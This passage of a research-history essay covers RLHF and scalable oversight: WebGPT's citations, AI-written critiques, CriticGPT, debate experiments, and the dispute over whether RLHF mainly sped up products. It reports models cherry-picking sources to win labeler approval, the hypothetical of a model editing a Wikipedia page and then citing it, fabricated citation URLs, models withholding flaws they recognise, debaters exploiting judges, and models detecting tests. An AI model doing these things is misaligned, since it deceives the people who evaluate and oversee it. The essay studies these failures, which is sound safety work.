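Selective quotation is harder to catch. Suppose nine out of ten good studies of a supplement found no effect, and the model quotes only the tenth. A careful labeler will approve the answer because the source is trustworthy and supports every sentence, and she never sees the other nine studies. The model chooses what the labeler sees, and the researchers acknowledged that their procedure rewards it for choosing references that labelers will find convincing.

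Best-of-$n$ could make this worse. If one browsing session in 64 finds a persuasive but unrepresentative page, the reward model may score that session's answer highest, since its input includes only the question, the answer and the quotations, not what the other sessions found.

The team reported early signs of the problem, but the evidence is thin. They wrote 60 questions, asking about each of 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions in a skeptical, a neutral and a believing way (for example, "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" is a believing version). The believing versions tended to get inaccurate answers more often, but the sample was too small for a firm conclusion. The models refuted the false beliefs more often than they affirmed them, and the researchers found no clear evidence that the phrasing changed this. A model could also make such mistakes by searching for the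 user's words and finding pages that share the user's assumptions, even if it hadn't learned to select sources that please labelers.

Citations can also mislead the people who use the finished system. Nakano and colleagues expected WebGPT to make fewer false statements than GPT-3 but to sound more authoritative, partly because of its citations. People already tend to rely too much on automated advice, a tendency called automation bias. The researchers recommended documenting the model's limits and doing more research, but did not measure how much users trusted it.

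In its post about WebGPT, OpenAI wrote that citations would eventually "not be enough to evaluate factual accuracy," and that it hoped methods like debate would help. In the supplement example, a second model could be rewarded for quoting evidence against the answer, such as the other nine studies. The paper describes this as a simple case of a model helping with its own evaluation, but the team did not try it. The team also wanted researchers from several disciplines to work out what makes a source reliable, since they did not expect everyone to accept their criteria.

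A more capable model might even create its own supporting evidence. The paper gives the example of a model that edits a Wikipedia page and then cites it. If a model did this by chance during training, reinforcement learning would probably make it more likely to do it again. The researchers considered the risk very low for WebGPT because it could only send searches to Bing and follow existing links. They argued that more capable models should require stronger evidence that giving them web access is safe, even during training.

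### Citations in later systems

WebGPT has one well-documented descendant. Hilton spent the first half of 2022 building a version that people could chat with, and handed it to Schulman when he left OpenAI. According to *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, that model eventually became ChatGPT. OpenAI's deep research agent does similar work, searching the web and writing a long report with citations, but the similarity and the shared developer don't by themselves show that it inherited WebGPT's method. Google's Gemini agent and most academic systems should count only as similar designs.

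Some of these systems cite made-up web addresses, which WebGPT's quote command ruled out. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) measured how often cited addresses were made up or no longer worked.

| System | Addresses per question | Made up | Not working, including made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 113.1 | 13.3% | Not given separately |
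| OpenAI deep research | 41.2 | 3.5% | 10.1% |
| Both research agents together | n/a | 10.7% | 16.2% |
| Eight models with web search | 3.0 to 24.3 | 4.8% | 6.8% |

At these rates, a typical Gemini report contains about 15 invented addresses and a typical OpenAI report contains one or two. Most of the OpenAI agent's broken links had once been real. The researchers suspected that an agent may combine patterns from several pages it has found into a plausible address, but they could not check this without access to the commercial systems' internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so newer agents may do better or worse.

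A citation may link to a real page that doesn't support the claim. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) notes that current research systems perform poorly on citation recall, the share of claims that their cited sources support. In many of these systems, some agents search and read, and another, the orchestrator, assembles the report. Facts can change each time one agent passes them to another. Errors built up in much the same way in the 2021 book summaries.

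The researchers compared each agent's output with its input to find where mistakes entered. In a system built on a smaller model, agents made things up at every stage. In two systems with stronger models, this was still the main error of the agents that searched and read, but the orchestrator's main error was attaching the wrong citations. Changes guided by this diagnosis raised citation recall by only about 5 points. WebGPT had fewer places for such errors to enter because a single model browsed and wrote its answer directly from saved quotations, although it still made mistakes when it paraphrased or combined them.

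Researchers also measure citation quality in different ways, and the results can differ widely. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) uses citation accuracy, the percentage of citations that correctly support their claims. If a report makes ten claims and correctly cites sources for only four, its citation accuracy is 100%, but its citation recall, the percentage of claims supported by citations, is 40%.

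A report that cited the one favorable supplement study and left out the other nine could score 100% on both. The same benchmark also scores how broadly and deeply reports cover a topic, which might expose the omission, but only if the scorer knows the other studies exist.

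## Can a model's written criticism help people find flaws they would miss?

WebGPT's citations showed labelers what supported an answer, but not what was wrong or missing. OpenAI's alignment team next trained a model to write critiques, short statements of a flaw in an output. A person may need an hour to find a mistake but only a minute to confirm it once somebody points it out. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues found in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) that labelers noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could see the model's critiques.

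The team could not show that critiques helped labelers choose the better of two summaries. The texts were also short enough for people to check without help. Evaluating a summary took about 10 minutes, according to *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), OpenAI's post accompanying the paper.

### Learning to criticize by imitation

Each summary in this project answered a question about one aspect of a text. In one story, the narrator admires a quiet king who does all the work himself, and the last line reveals that he is a character in the video game Minecraft. A labeler asked for a summary of the setting, and the answer described a medieval kingdom. The critique was that it should mention the video game. A revised summary, which the researchers called a refinement, placed the kingdom in Minecraft.

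Labelers wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries for over 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. The researchers trained a model on these, then had labelers criticize the model's summaries and rewrite them to fix each flaw. After another round of training, the model wrote 8 to 16 critiques of each summary, and labelers marked the ones that were valid and helpful. The final training set for this task included about 15,000 critiques, 14,000 refinements and 42,000 judgments of critiques.

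Saunders and colleagues used only behavior cloning, with no reward model or reinforcement learning. They trained a single network to write, criticize and revise summaries, and to predict whether a labeler would find a flaw in a summary and whether a labeler would find a critique helpful. They expected that the network could then use what it had learned about its mistakes as a summarizer when it wrote critiques.

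### Eight critiques for each summary

In the main experiment, labelers wrote down as many different flaws in a summary as they could find. Some worked without assistance, while others saw eight critiques from the best model, with duplicates removed, sorted by how helpful the model predicted they would be. A labeler could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it.

The researchers used three summaries for each question. Their best model wrote one, a labeler wrote an honest one, and the same labeler wrote a misleading one with a serious flaw that would be hard to find. Six other labelers who had not seen the text before each judged one of the three summaries, with or without help. The researchers chose texts of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, mostly longer than those used in training, so that the help would make a bigger difference.

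| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which labelers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Deliberate flaws found in misleading summaries | 27% | 45% |
| Share of labelers' critiques that the misleading summary's writer considered valid | 73% | 71% |
| Number of valid critiques per summary, according to the same writers | 0.62 | 0.96 |

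Labelers found more flaws in all three kinds of summary when they had the model's help. They took most of their critiques directly from the model and edited only 15% of those. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and most were omissions, but labelers also found additional serious flaws and inaccuracies. They took about as long as they did without help, plus roughly a minute for each additional critique.

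The paper's best evidence that the critiques helped comes from the misleading summaries. Their writers knew what flaw they had hidden and could check whether other labelers had found it. Labelers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it, with a standard error of 5 points on each figure. Labelers also listed more critiques when they had help, but this proves little by itself, because a labeler who sees eight suggestions may accept some bad ones. However, the writers considered about the same share of critiques valid with and without help, so labelers were not just accepting more bad suggestions.

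Even with the model's critiques, labelers missed more than half of the deliberate flaws. They also found 0.24 other valid flaws per summary, compared with 0.18 without critiques, but that difference is within the margin of error.

A former colleague of the team reviewed the work in an Alignment Forum post with the same title as OpenAI's, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*. In one randomly chosen example from the review, a misleading summary said that Israeli soldiers had come to take the mother of a girl named Yafa in the winter of 1990. The model pointed out that they had taken her father. A labeler working alone also caught the mistake. The reviewer called the results "a promising sign of life" but not yet a convincing demonstration of the approach.

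### Did labelers make better judgments?

Labelers in RLHF usually compare outputs instead of listing flaws, and the researchers first tested critiques on comparisons. They treated the combined judgment of five unassisted labelers as the correct answer and tested whether critiques brought a single labeler closer to it. Human-written critiques produced a statistically significant improvement, while the improvement from model-written critiques was small and within the noise. Labelers did compare summaries faster, but the researchers dropped the experiment because measuring any effect on accuracy would have taken far more labeling.

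This test could also have hidden a real benefit. If all five labelers overlooked the same flaw, a labeler who found it with the model's help would have counted as wrong.

Labelers who saw critiques rated model-written summaries lower, but nobody had an independent measure of what the ratings should have been. If critiques lower the ratings of two summaries equally, they don't change which one the labeler prefers. The team also did not train a summarizer on judgments made with critiques, so it is unknown whether the critiques would have led to better summaries.

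The texts were short, which limited how much critiques could help. The longest had roughly 3,000 words, about 12 minutes of reading, and the instructions told labelers to read only as much as they needed. A labeler who missed a flaw could usually have found it by reading more carefully. The model had also learned from critiques written by the same group of labelers, and Saunders and colleagues described the experiment as using models to make those labelers more careful. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether critiques help people find flaws they couldn't find however long they looked.

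Critiques may not be much easier to judge than summaries, though the 2019 team had hoped they would be. Labelers agreed on which of two critiques was more helpful about 75% of the time, no more often than they agreed on summaries. They may have agreed more often on whether a particular flaw existed.

### What changed with larger models

A model's criticism of its own work will become less useful as the model grows if its flaws become subtle faster than its critiques improve. Saunders and colleagues compared five models of different ability. Labelers found no flaw in over 30% of the best model's summaries, compared with under 15% of the weakest model's. Flawed summaries from better models were also harder for any of the models to criticize. But larger models still wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries than smaller models wrote of theirs.

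The researchers did not claim that this trend would always hold. Results on artificial tasks such as arithmetic were less consistent, and they did not know whether the trend would persist under reinforcement learning.

The best model's critiques were also helpful much less often than people's. One randomly chosen summary misspelled "principles" as "principals," and all five of the model's distinct critiques were about that word. Labelers marked three of them as helpful.

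Only larger models could use critiques to improve their summaries. The best results came when the model wrote eight critiques of its summary, picked the one it predicted would be most helpful, and revised the summary to address it. According to the Alignment Forum review, these revisions beat the original about 60% of the time. But the model did as well, and possibly better, when it wrote eight revisions without any critique and picked the one it predicted was least likely to have a flaw. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the critiques were needed.

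### Producing, recognizing and stating

Suppose a model writes a summary that leaves out Minecraft. When asked whether the summary has a flaw, the model gives an 80% probability that it does. When asked to name the flaw, it suggests moving a comma. A labeler who sees only that comment may approve the summary, even though the model rated it as probably flawed.

Saunders and colleagues compared these three abilities by measuring how much recognizing flaws and stating them each helped to pick the better of two answers. Suppose half of a model's answers are good. If it writes two answers to the same question, both will be good 25% of the time and both will be bad 25% of the time. The choice between them matters only in the other 50% of cases, when one is good and one is bad.

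| Ability | How to pick an answer | Success on mixed pairs | Final answer is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing | Take either one | 50% | 50% |
| Recognizing | Take the one the model thinks is less likely to have a flaw | 80% | 65% |
| Stating | Have the model criticize both, and take the one whose critique a person finds less serious | 60% | 55% |

The success rates in this table are invented for illustration. With them, the model's predictions lead to a good answer 65% of the time (25% from pairs of good answers, plus 80% of the 50% of pairs that are mixed). The 10-point gap between recognizing and stating represents information that the model can use to pick an answer but does not put into words for a person.

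Any scheme that relies on critiques has a problem if the model can tell that an answer is flawed but can't explain why, because people will then reward that answer. OpenAI noted in its post that this matters especially for systems that might try to mislead their supervisors or hide information.

A model trained only to recognize flaws would not be enough, because it can learn only from flaws that people label. If labelers don't know about a certain kind of security hole, they will mark code that contains it as safe. Saunders and colleagues argued that a model that writes critiques might still describe the hole, and a person could then check whether it was real.

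On summaries, the researchers found that models were better at recognizing flaws than at stating them, and the gap stayed about the same as models got larger. Logic puzzles also showed a gap. On six-digit addition and multiple-choice reading questions, however, models were better at stating flaws. The researchers thought this was because a person or program checked each critique, so a model could guess at a flaw without penalty if it was wrong. For summaries, showing people eight critiques instead of one narrowed the gap, but models still seemed better at recognizing flaws.

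OpenAI's post concluded that the models "know about some problems that they can't or don't articulate." This claim goes somewhat further than the measurements. A model can predict that an answer is flawed without identifying a specific flaw, for example by recognizing the style of a labeler who often makes mistakes. For summaries, labelers' judgments also served as the correct answers, even though the main experiment had shown that labelers miss many flaws. The gap is good evidence that the models had useful information that their critiques didn't convey, but it doesn't show that they had identified specific flaws and left them out.

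The team also tried a very simple form of debate on pairs of summaries, one honest and one misleading. The model wrote several critiques of each summary and predicted how helpful each critique would be. The team counted a summary as worse if its best critique had a higher predicted helpfulness than the other summary's best critique. This method picked the honest summary less often than comparing the model's direct estimates of how likely each summary was to have a flaw. More critiques improved the results, but they seemed to level off below those of the direct method. The researchers suspected that the helpfulness predictions favored trivial corrections over serious ones.

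### Bugs planted in code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model in the GPT-4 family, to find mistakes in Python code written by ChatGPT. The 2022 team had worked on summaries and had not used RLHF.

Contractors inserted a subtle bug into ChatGPT's code and wrote an explanation of it. They checked that a model critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, which was easier because they knew about at least one real bug. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used PPO to train the critic. Finally, they picked from 28 candidate critiques the one with the best combination of reward score and number of problems listed. Giving more weight to the number of problems caught more real bugs but also produced more false alarms.

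In one example, a program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". It checked whether the file's full path started with those characters, so it would also have opened files in "/safedir2". CriticGPT identified this security hole but also exaggerated several smaller issues in the program.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more planted bugs than contractors did. The contractors typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. For mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, the figure was 63%.

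The 63% figure is the better guide to real use, because CriticGPT had trained mainly on planted bugs. But this second set contained only mistakes that a person had already noticed, so it can't show how often CriticGPT finds ChatGPT's natural mistakes that people miss.

CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivia much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. To see whether people could filter these out, the researchers let contractors edit CriticGPT's critiques. They often deleted comments and only occasionally added their own. The edited critiques contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's and were about as thorough. Contractors working alone invented the fewest bugs but missed more real ones.

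Raters preferred the edited critiques 60% of the time over those that contractors wrote alone. OpenAI's post about the project, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), said that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time, but the figure measures raters' preferences, not how many bugs people found. OpenAI also announced that it was starting to add similar critics to its process for labeling training data.

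The researchers then tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a labeler had rated "flawless," most of it not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer and the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When other reviewers rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group, so the difference reflects both how well it picked out bad answers and how well it explained what was wrong with them.

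In the most direct test of human judgment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running the code. Critiques from an early critic did not significantly help them. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find pairs that people found hard to tell apart, but used only one critique per solution, and they thought more computation for the critic might have helped. Still, in both 2022 and 2024, critiques clearly helped people list flaws but had no clear effect on which output they judged better.

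McAleese and colleagues also returned to the gap between the flaws a model can recognize and the flaws it states. They trained separate models to recognize whether someone had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. A model trained to recognize flaws therefore doesn't reliably measure everything a critic could find, and the researchers left the question of the gap open.

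### Newer experiments with people

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested critiques and debate on questions with known answers, so they can measure accuracy directly. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, then had them work with it. In one study, participants answered hard questions on which GPT-4 was 75% accurate. Half read its arguments for both possible answers before chatting with it. Reading the arguments improved their accuracy when GPT-4 was wrong, but not overall. In another study, participants researched GPT-4's answers online, some with a research guide it had written. Both groups became more confident in its answers, even the wrong ones.

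Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed Bowman's 2022 experiment, in which people could chat with a model. On the academic questions, participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have beaten the model by giving their own answers when they already knew them and trusting it on the rest, without catching any mistakes in its reasoning. That strategy will help less as models come to know nearly everything their judges know.

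Debate has produced some better results. In the COVID-19 experiment mentioned earlier, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues reported that people judged claims correctly 70.1% of the time after a debate. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were correct 78.5% of the time.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. They arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. After two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers to a question, participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group could question a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, true or false. That group's accuracy did not change significantly,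 going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debate group started about 10 points lower, so its final lead of 9 points is less impressive than its gain of 16 points. An accuracy of 57.6% is also not far above guessing, although the topics were meant to be hard. When the researchers combined several people's answers after a debate and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Accuracy did not improve further when people discussed the debate with each other.

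### When the judge is another model

A weaker AI judge would be cheaper than a person, but Carro and colleagues found mixed results from debate. When they gave the judges no starting beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, possibly by chance, and that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offered an explanation for such differences. In their experiments, a stronger model answered a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its answer. A critic, another copy of that model, agreed or disagreed. A weaker model saw the problem, the answer and the arguments, and decided whether the answer was correct.

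Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairs of models tested and made no significant difference in the other two. Where it helped, it raised scores by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers.

Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. In the two pairs where the critic didn't help, it was about as accurate as the judge, and the judge did less checking when it had a critique to read. This pattern is plausible but needs more testing, because the study had only five pairs. They also found that one critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

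These experiments tested judges' accuracy without training models on their verdicts. Carro and colleagues describe two projects from 2026 that used debate in training. Wells and colleagues improved models' mathematical reasoning with a weaker AI judge, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues found less reward hacking with debate than with ordinary feedback from an AI judge.

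## Did the work help with tasks people cannot judge, or mainly make products better?

By the end of 2022, learning from human feedback had clearly made OpenAI's language models more useful to customers. It had helped much less with tasks that people cannot judge, which were Christiano's reason for developing it. Some people in AI safety concluded that the work had mainly sped up a dangerous technology. Christiano disagreed, but he admitted a misjudgment that makes it harder to defend starting the work so early.

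### From summaries to InstructGPT

Christiano writes in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that the 2020 summarization paper brought the method to the point where it seemed ready for production. Part of the team then applied it to products under Ryan Lowe, while others moved on to book summarization and critiques. Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Leike and Christiano worked on both the book project and the main product project.

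That product project was InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It extended the summarization method to requests that customers had typed into OpenAI's models, only about 4% of which asked for a summary. Some 40 contractors wrote answers for GPT-3 to imitate and ranked the models' outputs, and the researchers then used a reward model and PPO, as in the summarization work. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion.

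Ouyang and colleagues argued that this was progress in alignment as well as a product improvement. If a safety technique makes a model worse at other tasks, developers have a reason not to use it. Reinforcement learning lowered InstructGPT's scores on several standard language tests, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text. The final training run for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

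Labelers could judge most of these requests without help, and the mistakes that remained were often obvious. For example, when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT generated the answer that some experts believe it helps the brain leave its altered state. The researchers acknowledged that their work to improve existing systems did not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman ones.

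One result was more relevant to tasks people cannot judge. InstructGPT followed instructions involving computer code and languages other than English more readily than GPT-3 did, though very little of its training data involved either. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story. If good behavior spreads to tasks that nobody supervised, people may not have to judge everything. But the researchers picked these prompts as illustrations and did not measure how often this happened. The French prompt also wasn't a task people cannot judge, since any French speaker could have judged the story.

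By the end of 2022, developers were using InstructGPT models and OpenAI had released ChatGPT. The research aimed at tasks people cannot judge had produced book summaries that readers rated well below human-written ones, and critiques that helped labelers list more flaws without clearly improving their choices between summaries. Neither project had shown that AI help lets people train a better model.

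### The argument over ChatGPT

Christiano published his defense of the work in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. He argued that researchers needed a working basic method before they could study how it fails, and that debate and recursive reward modeling reuse its parts. He also argued that the work had barely changed the pace of AI. RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now," he wrote, because imitation worked nearly as well.

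In any case, he thought it was unwise to slow AI down by leaving it worse at doing what people want. He compared this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones. He also expected much of the delay to be temporary, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then invest more abruptly once they realized their mistake.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. In his view, the method had removed an obstacle to selling AI, and ChatGPT had then set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that its effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of additional investment in AI. He said he had been making the commercial argument for two years to people who defended RLHF research partly by saying it would not matter much to business.

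Christiano answered that ChatGPT's underlying model was much better than GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT had succeeded because it was built for conversation, anyone could easily use it, and the public had not noticed how much language models had improved. He thought people would have noticed anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

The $10 billion figure turned out not to be the main disagreement. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano had assumed a narrower definition of AI investment and said he could probably accept that.

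| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| How much sooner ChatGPT's release will bring powerful AI | 1 to 4 weeks | Closer to 8 to 16 weeks |
| How much of ChatGPT's impact came from RLHF | Little, since imitating good conversations would have had a very similar effect | At least half |
| Whether others would have developed RLHF | Yes, when it mattered commercially | Not clearly |

Habryka's larger estimate rested partly on a guess that money attracted by ChatGPT would speed up advanced AI three to five times as much as other AI investment. Christiano also guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early language-model training, had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI a few days closer. Those two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. Both men's estimates are guesses, and most of the difference between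 the estimates comes from the last two rows of the table.

### How much did RLHF add to imitation?

OpenAI trained text-davinci-003, released days before ChatGPT, with reinforcement learning against a reward model, but had not done this with text-davinci-002. Comparing the two models was an imperfect test of how much that training helped. Christiano said that side-by-side comparisons had shown real but modest differences. However, other commenters pointed out that OpenAI had trained the older model to imitate outputs that human reviewers rated highest, so it had also learned from people's judgments. The newer model may have differed in other ways too, such as the text it first learned from.

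The InstructGPT paper contains a more direct comparison. Labelers preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time over a model of the same size trained only by imitation, and 85% of the time over the original GPT-3. Under the 2017 preference formula, these rates correspond to gaps of 1.0 and 1.7 points. On this scale, imitation accounts for about 0.7 points of the improvement and RLHF for the other 1.0.

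This calculation is rough, since the same formula would put GPT-3 with examples in its prompt slightly above the imitation model, whereas labelers ranked it below. InstructGPT also learned from more human work than the imitation model, because it used rankings for 33,000 prompts in addition to written answers for about 13,000. As in 2020, the researchers did not test how well imitation would do with the same amount of labelers' time. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that imitation works nearly as well, unless customers cared much less about the difference than labelers did.

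Average quality may also be the wrong measure for a company deciding whether to release a chatbot. One commenter suggested that RLHF does more to prevent bad answers than to produce good ones. Habryka cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which became notorious for hostile replies in February 2023. He called it "economically unviable," relying on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Others thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF had not.

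Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has since taken a view closer to Habryka's. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* (2026), he said that RLHF made public chatbots possible and gave OpenAI a huge advantage over Google. In that remark, he doesn't distinguish RLHF from the imitation training that came before it.

### Would others have done it anyway?

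Christiano's main example was John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who, according to an interview by Kara Manke of UC Berkeley, led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT. Schulman already specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Christiano thought Schulman would have built this or something equally good without the earlier work.

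Habryka was unconvinced because Schulman also cared about safety. If someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercial AI, he thought, Schulman might have left it alone. He wanted to see RLHF teams at organizations with no close ties to Christiano. He also noted that no other lab except Anthropic had built its own RLHF system in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. (The gap was in fact nearly two and a half years, from June 2020 to November 2022.)

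Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) a month after the InstructGPT paper. Its researchers updated their reward models and policies about once a week with fresh human feedback. Habryka did not count Anthropic's work as independent evidence because many of the people involved had worked at OpenAI. That is reasonable, but it leaves very little evidence either way. Other companies' later adoption of RLHF doesn't show when they would have developed it themselves, because ChatGPT's success gave them an obvious reason to copy its methods.

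The replaceability argument also limits the credit Christiano can claim. If others would soon have developed RLHF, his team did little harm by developing it early, but also little good unless the extra time was useful. He said it was, because researchers could start sooner on the next steps, debate and task decomposition.

### Off by two orders of magnitude

In the same discussion, Christiano wrote that the argument he found most compelling against the work's impact was that most of the methods meant to follow RLHF had not worked well with GPT-3 and seemed to have started working only with later models. On this argument, his team could have let others develop RLHF and meanwhile studied approaches suited to smaller models. He wrote that he had expected debate and decomposition to "start working interestingly with curie-sized models" but was off by about two orders of magnitude.

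Curie was a smaller version of GPT-3, with about 7 billion parameters by outside researchers' estimates. Christiano didn't specify whether he meant parameters or training compute. If he meant parameters, a hundred times Curie would be about 700 billion, or four times the largest GPT-3. None of the models in the 2021 book project or the 2022 critique project came close to that size.

Larger models have since helped, but size was probably not the only obstacle. The GPT-4 critics of 2024 did much better than those of 2022, but in the 2026 debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, people's accuracy was still not far above guessing.

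The early work was therefore premature for its most ambitious purpose, but researchers could already study how the simple method fails. The copying seen in 2019 and the over-optimization seen in 2020 both appeared in models smaller than Curie, and Barnes and Christiano found obfuscated arguments without using a model.

Christiano also valued the engineering experience. He complained that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, often dismissed plans as too complicated to work in practice, including some not much more complicated than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters. In Christiano's experience, most such difficulties shrink once people start building. OpenAI used RLHF to train its 2024 critic, but work on products had made the method common by then, so the critic is weak evidence that researchers needed to start in 2017.

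Christiano thought critics could make a stronger case that safety researchers had done harm by pointing to their involvement in training language models at all than by pointing to RLHF.

### Can approval reach the hard cases?

Other critics worried less about the pace of AI than about whether human approval could ever be a good enough guide. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) separated problems that better RLHF could solve from "fundamental" ones, which only a different method could fully overcome. They put information hidden from human evaluators in the first group, citing the 2017 robot hand as an example.

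"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (2023) calls it a fundamental problem that people can judge difficult work badly even with complete information and plenty of time. It cites, among other evidence, the 2022 finding that labelers missed more than half of the serious errors in summaries. This finding is weaker support than it seems, because labelers could usually have found those errors by reading more carefully.

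The second fundamental problem Casper and colleagues identify is that people can be misled, so training can reward work that only looks good. Comparisons can also penalize good work that is hard to recognize. In their example, judges always give one kind of answer 1 point. They give a second kind 10 points when they notice its merits, which happens 40% of the time, and 0 otherwise, so they prefer the first kind in 60% of comparisons.

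The second kind averages 4 points but loses 60% of comparisons with the first. Under the 2017 formula, the reward model would score it about 0.4 points lower, and training would steer the policy away from it. Numerical ratings would preserve the difference between 1 and 10, but they are less consistent than comparisons.

AI assistants might help judges notice those merits. Casper and colleagues replied that assistance can't be a complete solution because someone must first make sure the assistant is aligned, which they called the bootstrapping problem. In three experiments they cited, people disagreed with AI feedback in up to 10%, 22% and 46% of cases. They recommended combining several safeguards that fail in different ways, but admitted that such safeguards may be hard to find.

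Recursive reward modeling bootstraps from an assistant whose work people can judge unaided. But the 2018 proposal left open whether small errors would grow from one stage to the next, and the book project only partly tested this.

Christiano agreed that simple RLHF might eventually fail completely. He wrote that if the whole approach was unworkable, most of the benefits he claimed for it would not be real. But he thought nearly all the arguments for failure applied to systems above human level, and nobody knew how far above. He also considered it an open question whether training would produce systems that deceive their supervisors despite simple countermeasures. He thought the existing arguments might justify a probability of 50%, but not 90%.

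He also rejected the objection that RLHF hides problems by training away their symptoms, because researchers can still train models without RLHF, or use weak judges and have stronger judges check the results. The 2024 experiments on misleading answers took the second approach, using known correct answers as the final check.

The two sides were closer than their conclusions suggest, since neither expected unaided human approval to be enough for the hardest work. Christiano saw combining human and AI feedback as a way to improve RLHF, and hoped such improvements would align modestly superhuman systems. Casper and colleagues wanted developers to rely less on RLHF.

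### What laboratories use now

Leike, who now works at Anthropic, described the company's methods in a January 2026 post, *Alignment is not solved*. To stop models from taking harmful actions when working as agents, his colleagues added examples to imitate, new tasks for reinforcement learning, and machine-generated data for reward modeling. He reported that the behavior had fallen to essentially zero, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

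Anthropic still used imitation, reward models and reinforcement learning, but AI systems were doing more of the judging. The 2018 proposals had left the final judgment to a person. Leike considered automated auditing the best available measure of how well a model behaves. One AI system puts the model in a difficult situation and tries to provoke bad behavior, for example by threatening to shut it down unless it harms people. Another then judges what the model did. Claude also did most of the reading of the resulting transcripts.

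Leike called the measure very imperfect, and he was assessing his own employer's models. He also reported signs that models could detect when they were being tested, although he thought this explained only a small part of the improvement.

Methods for helping people judge AI output had not advanced as far. Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 studying scalable oversight for "hard fuzzy tasks," which have no clear test of success, and made little progress. The team's best guess was that the fuzzy tasks it had labels for didn't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques could help little. Leike wrote that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because people could read and understand what the models produced.

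Progress was easier to measure where researchers already had correct answers. One measure Leike mentioned, the performance gap recovered, is how far a method gets from a weak supervisor's performance toward the performance reached by training on correct answers. If the weak supervisor's accuracy is 60% and training on correct answers gives 90%, a method that reaches 81% has recovered 70% of the gap. Like sandwiching, this measure can't be used on questions that nobody knows how to answer.

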